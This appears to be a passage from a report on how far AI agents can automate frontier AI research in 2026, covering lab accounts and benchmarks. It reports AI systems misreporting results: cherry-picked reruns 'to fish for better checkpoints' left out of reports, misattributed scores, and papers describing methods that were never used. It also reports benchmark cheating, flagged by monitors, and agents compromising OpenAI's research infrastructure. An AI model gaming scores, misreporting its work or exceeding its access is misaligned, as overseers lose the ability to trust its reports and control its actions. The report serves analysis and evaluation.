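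Systems now finish their work far more reliably than in Beel and colleagues' test. All 75 runs produced a program and a paper, although 16 needed at least one restart after technical failures such as timeouts. Systems can now avoid invented references too. The AI Scientist-v2 and ScientistOne take their references from database searches and invented none. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher rely on the language model's memory, and 21 per cent of DeepScientist's references and 9 per cent of AI-Researcher's did not exist. All four systems used the same underlying model, so the improvement came from a better scaffold rather than a better model.

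Reported scores were still unreliable in some systems. The AI Scientist-v2 failed the check on seven papers, and in four of them the writing model had taken a number from the wrong experiment. The writing model receives summaries from all four stages of the search, including variants that the system did not select. In one case, the final program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, from one of these variants. The wrong numbers looked plausible, so someone reading only the PDF would not notice them. Most made the result look better, though one made it look worse.

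Most systems wrote papers that matched their code poorly. AutoResearchClaw did worst, with only three of its 15 papers matching, because its writing stage works from descriptions of the experiments without seeing the program's logic. It invented names for algorithms and described more sophisticated methods than the ones it had used. Sakana AI's three workshop papers had similar problems a year earlier.

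ScientistOne attaches a source to each factual claim while it writes, then checks the draft against those sources. This evidently helps, but Google designed both the system and the audit, and the system's safeguards resemble the audit's checks. ScientistOne also had one serious failure, a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model when the program was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's later summary of the work, attributes this kind of description to the rival systems and does not mention that ScientistOne produced the example.

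Human authors also misreport results. Meng and colleagues write that all five systems matched or exceeded human experts on every task, but in their own table three of the systems did worse than the experts on cloud costs, one of them only slightly. Nobody can tell how much worse the AI-written papers are without auditing human-written papers in the same way.

Overstated claims are harder to check than numbers. An automated reviewer gave three ScientistOne papers on the same task overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues report that the system's rejected papers tended to contain exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", which its checks did not fully catch, while the accepted papers made more careful claims from the same data.

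The four checks also don't establish whether an experiment tests its hypothesis. They might have caught the misplaced penalty in Sakana AI's accepted paper, but probably not the overlap between training and test data, because rerunning the program on the same data would have reproduced its accuracy. The paper also wrongly credits a textbook with the LSTM, but checking that the cited works exist would not have caught this, since the textbook is real.

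## What frontier AI development involves beyond writing a paper

Even an error-free paper would cover only a small part of the work behind a new frontier model. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a list of the tasks in AI R&D under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Writing a paper falls under "communicate", along with giving feedback and reporting progress. According to the website Envisioning, Epoch AI objects to forecasts of research automation that rely on easily measured proxies, such as the length of the tasks an agent can finish. The same objection applies to counting accepted papers.

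AI-scientist systems also design, run and analyse experiments to produce a paper, so a fair comparison with frontier AI development has to consider each stage separately.

### Choosing and ranking ideas

A laboratory's research questions include whether a technique would improve a model, how a model might behave on a new test, and what causes a behaviour that staff have noticed. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that working with capable models has given employees far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Ranking these ideas is harder than coming up with them, because experiments compete for the same computing power.

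The 2025 systems did little ranking of this kind. Sakana AI's researchers picked The AI Scientist's ideas to suit a workshop, and nobody had to judge whether an idea would improve a leading model. The system's runs also did not build on its earlier papers.

AI may be able to help choose research directions. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But choosing between two existing ideas by a fixed measure is much easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on next.

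### Designing experiments

Chan and colleagues note that researchers at this stage write code, gather data and, increasingly, use AI models to generate data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's internal use of agents, adds two jobs: writing the evaluations used to judge a model and building the infrastructure to test an idea at scale.

The AI Scientist-v2 did little of this. It trained small networks on ready-made datasets, and each experiment was a self-contained program that nobody else had to build on. Code in a laboratory has to work with existing code, and colleagues have to be able to change it later. Anthropic counts this as half of what makes code good, and whether the code works as the other half. The company says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

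### Running and monitoring experiments

Experiments in The AI Scientist-v2 could run for an hour at most, so dropping one that kept crashing wasted little computing power. A large training run uses many machines, and abandoning it wastes far more. Researchers have to watch for signs of failure and intervene during the run, often relying on rules of thumb. Chan and colleagues describe this work as particularly tricky, and in March 2026 they found only limited data on how well AI could help with it.

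Anthropic has since given an example in which a routine upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two to three days. This is a single case that the company selected, but no 2025 AI-scientist system faced such a problem, because none ran anything on this scale.

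### Analysing results

Chan and colleagues report that AI already helps researchers draw charts and find patterns across many runs. The AI Scientist did both within a single study, but its analysis ended with choosing which results to write up.

A laboratory also uses the analysis to choose its next experiments and decide whether an idea deserves a larger, more expensive test. A method that helps a small network may not help a large one. The workshop papers did not have to address this, and reviewers could recommend accepting Sakana AI's paper without knowing how its training penalty would affect a modern language model.

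### Getting an improvement into the next model

According to OpenAI, the final step is to integrate winning ideas into "a core training run", which produces a main model, and a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. A paper requires nothing comparable, because it can be complete even if it reports only a small gain or none.

An Anthropic project from April 2026 shows how much work can remain after a good experimental result. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and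 about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

The agents did far more here than the 2025 systems, and they were scored on a measure that didn't depend on reviewers' tastes. But Anthropic says the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", so it could have made a strong paper without improving the company's next model.

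Other work by agents has gone into products without a paper. In July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison quoted an OpenAI announcement that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had improved kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. OpenAI said the improvements had helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent. Cheaper serving does not make a model more capable, but it can free computing power for research.

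### Why speeding up one step has a limited effect

Suppose that a share *s* of the work can be automated and that AI makes this share *k* times faster. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part takes. If writing papers made up 5 per cent of the work of developing a model, software that made the writing instant would shorten a 100-day job to 95 days, making it about 5 per cent faster. The 5 per cent share is hypothetical and may well be too high, since a laboratory can improve a model without publishing anything.

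| Share of the work automated (hypothetical) | That share twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The formula assumes that people do the tasks in sequence and that the amount of each task stays the same, but neither is exactly true. It can overstate the gain when two tasks run side by side, because speeding up the shorter one saves no time. It can understate the gain when the fast step partly replaces a slow one. For example, a laboratory that can run ten times as many experiments might not need to choose them so carefully.

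Both companies describe bottlenecks of the kind the formula predicts. At Anthropic, engineers began producing code faster than their colleagues could review it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

Safety problems can also become the bottleneck. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Faster coding might have shortened the repairs, but the company would still have had to decide when it was safe to continue.

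### GPT-5.6 Sol and the training of Luna

The best-known claim that an AI system has done part of this work on a commercial model dates from July 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the largest called Sol and the smallest Luna. OpenAI announced that Sol had post-trained Luna by itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Post-training follows the long initial training on text and other data, and teaches a model particular skills and behaviour.

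A researcher had asked Sol, in what OpenAI called a "fairly under-specified prompt", to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at the presentation that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

Her colleague Jason Liu then narrowed the claim. Most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol's task was to adapt it to a smaller model and run the training. Liu still considered this "a huge deal", since the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

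It is not clear that the run produced the Luna that customers use. In an exchange reprinted in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by the blogger thezvi, Nikola Jurkovic asked OpenAI to confirm his understanding that Sol had only taken a configuration, made small changes to a scheduling file and started a run in a controlled environment, separately from Luna's real post-training. Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied that Sol had not rebuilt the company's infrastructure or data from scratch, but had done much more than press a play button, and that the task had previously needed skilled employees. His reply did not settle whether the run was part of Luna's real development. thezvi judged the achievement "impressive but overstated", which seems right.

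OpenAI showed only a redacted version of the prompt. The public accounts also leave open how many attempts Sol needed, whether anyone corrected it while it worked, and how the resulting model compared with one post-trained by people.

Liu's estimate gives a rough idea of how much time is saved. If developing a model takes 26 weeks and no other work can happen during the two weeks that Sol saved, development would take 24 weeks, a speed-up of about 8 per cent. The gain would be smaller if other teams could keep working during those two weeks, which they probably could. But the saving recurs with every model, and post-training is one of many jobs that agents might take over.

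OpenAI's own tests suggest why the existing configuration mattered. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch, describes several tests of research ability, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement, gives the scores:

| Test | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix | 50% | 68.3% |
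| KernelGen 1P | Write faster kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model on one chip | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train a small open model within five hours on one chip | 38.8% | 50.3% |

The percentages measure different things. On NanoGPT, the score is the percentage cut in training time. Sol cut it by about a tenth, while the best human solution cut it by 72 per cent. On PostTrainBench Lite, 100 per cent means matching a version of the same model that was trained to follow instructions. Sol achieved, on average, about half the improvement needed to match that version.

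In the system card, OpenAI concludes that its models "do not yet reliably design and execute full post-training recipes" across different models and goals. This agrees with Liu's account, in which Sol adapted a recipe that people had already gotten working. OpenAI also warns that success on the small NanoGPT task does not show that a model can design and run initial training at frontier scale. It places all three GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

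### Anthropic's account of its own work

Anthropic's June essay covers ordinary work across the company. It divides building a frontier model into engineering (which includes writing code and overseeing training) and research (which includes choosing and interpreting experiments). The company says people doing engineering now supply the goal but no longer need to specify the method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it remains much weaker at choosing goals.

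Anthropic reports a larger increase in the amount of code its engineers merge than in their useful output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged as of May. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 people from its research teams in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate such gains. It does not estimate how much sooner a new model is ready as a result, which matters most for frontier development.

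Anthropic's most dramatic number comes from a test in which people fix everything in advance except the method. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training runs. The comparison between models is more informative and shows very fast progress on verifiable tasks, meaning those that a program can score.

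Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025.

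These were moments when the researcher was already known to have gone wrong, so the researcher's move was easier to beat. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time. How Claude would do over a whole project depends on how often researchers go wrong, which Anthropic does not report. The test shows improvement from one model to the next, but it does not show that Claude has better judgement than the people it works with.

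Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learned to choose research problems, each researcher could direct much more work than before. People still choose the problems, and Anthropic expects the objection that this choice matters most. It replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which the company says Claude does well.

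This is a serious argument, and the formula supports it up to a point. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that were 5 per cent of the time and everything else became instant, development would go 20 times faster. But code review and waiting for training runs to finish are part of everything else, and neither is close to instant. The percentage is also a loose description of people's work, and the essay includes no measurement to support it.

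### What OpenAI reported later in 2026

In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown greatly.

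OpenAI also used Epoch AI's six categories to sort the text that agents produced for its researchers. Agents did more in every category in August than in January. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year, and technical help and monitoring runs grew considerably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, since an important decision can fit in one sentence. However, OpenAI states separately that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

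Over the previous six months, people also had to intervene at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI defines an intern as working under direction, so this does not contradict the announcement, but it shows that the definition allows for a lot of direction.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, examines where agents still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. The researchers who used coding agents most were spending up to $23,000 a day on them. Monitoring large runs, which the 2025 systems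 never had to do, had become one of the agents' stronger skills, but some of the software needed to run a finished model still depended on people.

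## Tests of stronger agents on open-ended research in 2026

Sakana AI produced its accepted paper with language models released in 2024. By mid-2026, agents built on newer models could work on a project for days without help, so they might also be able to do research that experts value. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI can't show whether they do, because people at both companies still choose the problems and step in when agents go wrong. Tests in which outsiders gave an agent a research question and left it to work provide better evidence.

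### Grading by people who had studied the same question

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The graders have spent months on the question, whereas an ordinary reviewer may have only a few hours. The work is open-ended because the agent has to decide what to test and what would count as an answer.

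The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper, by a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, whose authors include Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, is about tabular foundation models, ready-made networks that make predictions from tables of data. Its goal is to detect distribution shift, a change in the incoming data that can make their predictions unreliable.

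The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets large enough for a serious answer. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting graphics processors (GPUs), a Linux machine and full access to the web. Each could check its remaining time and money at any point and pass work to subagents, copies of the model with their own instructions. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

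People intervened three times, without giving the agents scientific advice. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the agents' sessions. At the original five-day deadline, both agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated a weak reject, so the researchers gave them another day. The researchers also asked for a rewrite because the papers were very hard to read.

### Two clear rejections

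| Criterion | Personas paper | Distribution-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa of AISI, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Nguyen objected to the other paper's main inference, in which the agent concluded that no signal from inside the network would work because the few it had tried did not. Both graders complained that the writing buried the important points.

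They also found the literature reviews impressive and the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own initial ones. The personas agent produced one result that Africa's team found potentially interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

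The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from the OpenClaw fault. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the agent on the distribution-shift question diagnosed and fixed the problem. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted the outcome, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Systems from 2024 often got stuck this way, so the agents' engineering is an improvement.

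Reporting was also better than in the 2025 papers, which contained many invented or misreported results. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the record of model calls and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The agents dropped attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

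### Why the papers failed

Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes in the agents' logs. One is poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The personas agent planned to compare three methods over 42 hours of exploration. After seeing some basic positive results from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The researchers had anticipated this from pilot runs and told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours, but a subagent could waive the rule if it thought the exploration was sufficient.

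The agents were also uncreative when a design turned out to be weak. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, such as that the personas agent had chosen traits that made its task as easy as possible. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and scaling back their claims, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment or asked the question differently. Africa noticed that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, the next one was narrower and less interesting.

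The agent on the distribution-shift question considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of exploring further it tried to argue that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. It could have given the question to a subagent whose context did not include the failed attempts. The test may have encouraged this behaviour, because it required a paper and did not let the agent report that it had nothing worth publishing.

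Both agents managed their budgets badly, leaving more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the days passed. Each had a paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool, but only one used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, past the limit of nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. An agent on a long project has to keep compressing its record of earlier work to fit the model's limited context, and explicit rules can get lost when it does.

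The co-authors disagree about the underlying cause. Some would call the second failing faulty reasoning, or an early conclusion that the agent failed to abandon, rather than a lack of creativity. The cause matters for forecasts because a better scaffold might fix a lost instruction or a badly spent budget more easily than poor judgement.

The AI reviews are weak evidence that software can recognise bad research, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have performed just as well. If software does have this ability, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to do better. The reviews also listed the most damaging objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. When the outside tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

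### A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues reran the distribution-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. If Sol stopped early, a program sent it a new review of its paper and made it continue.

Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, and by the time it began to scale up a candidate solution, it had little left for the experiments or the paper. The draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices, and no new contribution. Sol did clearly better than Opus 4.8 in one respect, because it found and used a dataset with a real-world shift, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

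Pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had produced much worse papers, so more reasoning helps. The researchers asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the scaffold based on the logs of those runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents did, and none of the changes seemed to solve the underlying problems.

### How much the rejections prove

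Two rejections are weak evidence by themselves, because two typical human papers would both be rejected 57 per cent of the time at the 2025 NeurIPS acceptance rate of 24.5 per cent. The reviews and logs are more informative. Graders gave the lowest or second-lowest overall score, and the logs show specific decisions that a competent researcher would probably not have made.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh on a different approach. This can't fully explain the rejections, since the agents' own reviewer also rejected the drafts, often for the same reasons.

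The fault in OpenClaw is a more serious complication because it forced the agent to restart from its project files 14 times in the distribution-shift run and five times in the personas run, losing some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this made little difference because the two papers were about equally poor. That comparison is weak because the two runs addressed different questions. The Codex run, which did not have this fault, is better evidence.

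The agents had less time and far less computing power than the original researchers, who spent months on their papers. More time might not have helped, since the agents left so much of their budget unused. Stronger models might have done better, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company deliberately limits what it can do in frontier AI research. Kirgis's team planned further tests on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

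The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have affected how the team designed the test and read the logs. They published the reviews, and the logs and code for the paper that is now public, so that others can check. They also concede that frontier AI development may not depend much on this kind of open-ended research. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, agents could greatly speed up frontier development without being able to write a good NeurIPS paper.

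### Matching a training method that people had discovered

Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, is closer to the work of a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training technique that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments.

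This task is partly verifiable because it has a score, but the agent has to find the method itself. Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and correcting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

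Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, so chance made a useless method look better. The transcripts contain evidence that both recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report omitted its own reruns. Both reports also described the new mechanisms at length, although these did very little, and barely mentioned the existing work they were based on.

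That is quite different from the honest negative results that Kirgis and colleagues saw. Incentives may explain the difference, since an agent writing a paper could finish with a negative finding, but in Epoch AI's test only a higher score counted as success. In both cases a person would have had to check the work before relying on it.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out before Epoch AI finished its analysis. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble both finding a new idea and implementing a known one, which makes the evidence about their engineering less encouraging.

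Models also produced few new ideas in an experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI company. The company asked several models, including Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to improve their score on a task without internet access. The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of them found a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions combined techniques similar to published ones.

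### The same model on measurable problems

Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind both rejected papers, did far better when its goal was to improve a set of benchmark scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks.

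Four agents first surveyed the literature on a given behaviour. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. The agent reads the survey, the results so far and any new literature, and chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so that it can't invent a justification afterwards.
3. Monitoring models check that the code matches the description and uses no forbidden data.
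4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the result and posts it where all five agents can see it.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the small model's score before the agents train it, and the optimum is a perfect score. The share of this gap that a method closes is measured on three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of those shares. If a method closes 90, 60 and 0 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50 per cent, but the geometric mean is zero because the three numbers are multiplied together. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving scores on some benchmarks and neglecting another. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly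 damage the model's general abilities.

The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is much better evidence than self-reported success in a paper, because the agents controlled neither the test nor the scoring.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

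The comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, so chance has probably inflated it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can search through promising methods on a scale that people can't match, rather than as a direct comparison.

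A fairer comparison tested whether agents needed people to set their direction. In 30 runs, an agent started from one of the human ideas, and in 30 others it chose its own. The two groups performed about equally well. For problems like these, the agents apparently did not show the lack of judgement that ruined the NeurIPS papers.

The most likely reason is fast feedback. An agent can train for half an hour, see from the score that an idea is bad, and move on. It does not have to judge whether the evidence is sufficient or the question is worth pursuing, because people decided both when they chose the benchmarks. The standard for success was also lower than Epoch AI's, because the agents had to improve small models with known weaknesses, whereas SDPO improved on a method that was already strong.

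The agents relied heavily on published approaches. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on earlier research. Chen and colleagues could get more novel methods by accepting only those that a language model rated as sufficiently new. In a separate behavioural audit, the novel method did much better on one behaviour and worse on another.

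Even with these checks, agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, as Sol and Fable 5 did in Epoch AI's test. Others had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, although one lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

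In an early trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive given that Sonnet used only about 2,400 examples, but the audit covers only the behaviours Sonnet was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to research whose success is hard to measure.

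### Judging which research is worth doing

Research proposals are a good test of judgement because nobody can score them automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had a language model write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to rate them on a five-point scale. The researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. *TASTE* kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other and the raters were confident.

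Fable 5, the best model, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77 per cent. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

It did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the same 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suggest the difference arises because, when two proposals address the same question, models seem to focus too much on how directly each one answers it.

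Human judgement is not a very reliable standard either, since the researchers' estimated agreement with each other was only 53 per cent before the discussions and filtering. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post objected that neither the raters nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might have helped both, but it may not have narrowed the gap.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, even though both are among the best models on general tests of agents. The test had so few pairs that small differences between models mean little.

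*IdeaTaste* (2026) is a larger test, with more than 90,000 proposals from six language models. The models saw the research literature up to 2025, and the researchers compared their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and general methods but rarely the specific approaches that human researchers pursued. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human ones, with the largest gap on expected success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the models were not simply finding equally good alternatives. The agents in the shadow evaluations similarly formed sensible first hypotheses but planned poor tests of them.

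Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's regular work, which includes planning research projects as well as unrelated jobs such as graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a month later that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Because the tests mix research with other work, they provide only indirect evidence about research.

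Practice inside the companies is consistent with these results. According to AISI's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still choose which to pursue.

### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models are acquiring research judgement. It separated judgement from programming by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a second agent, the same in every run, wrote all the code. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making models resistant to adversarial prompts. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

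Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match the human expert. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above human level. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has risen much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no acceleration.

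These results show that models can both program and decide what to try. They are consistent with the failures on open-ended questions, because Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problem and the measure of success in advance and deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback. The agents that wrote the NeurIPS papers had no score they could use to tell that an experiment was too small or that they had given up on a hypothesis too soon. The test may even understate what models can do on the kind of task it covers, since an average run by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's.

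## Why an accepted AI-written paper would be a poor government trigger

By 2026, agents could do much of a laboratory's well-defined work, but experts still rejected the papers these agents wrote. The paper criterion, which requires a government to investigate or act once an AI-written paper passes peer review, is based on the assumption that the ability to do laboratory work and the ability to write acceptable papers go together.

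### How the wording changes the result

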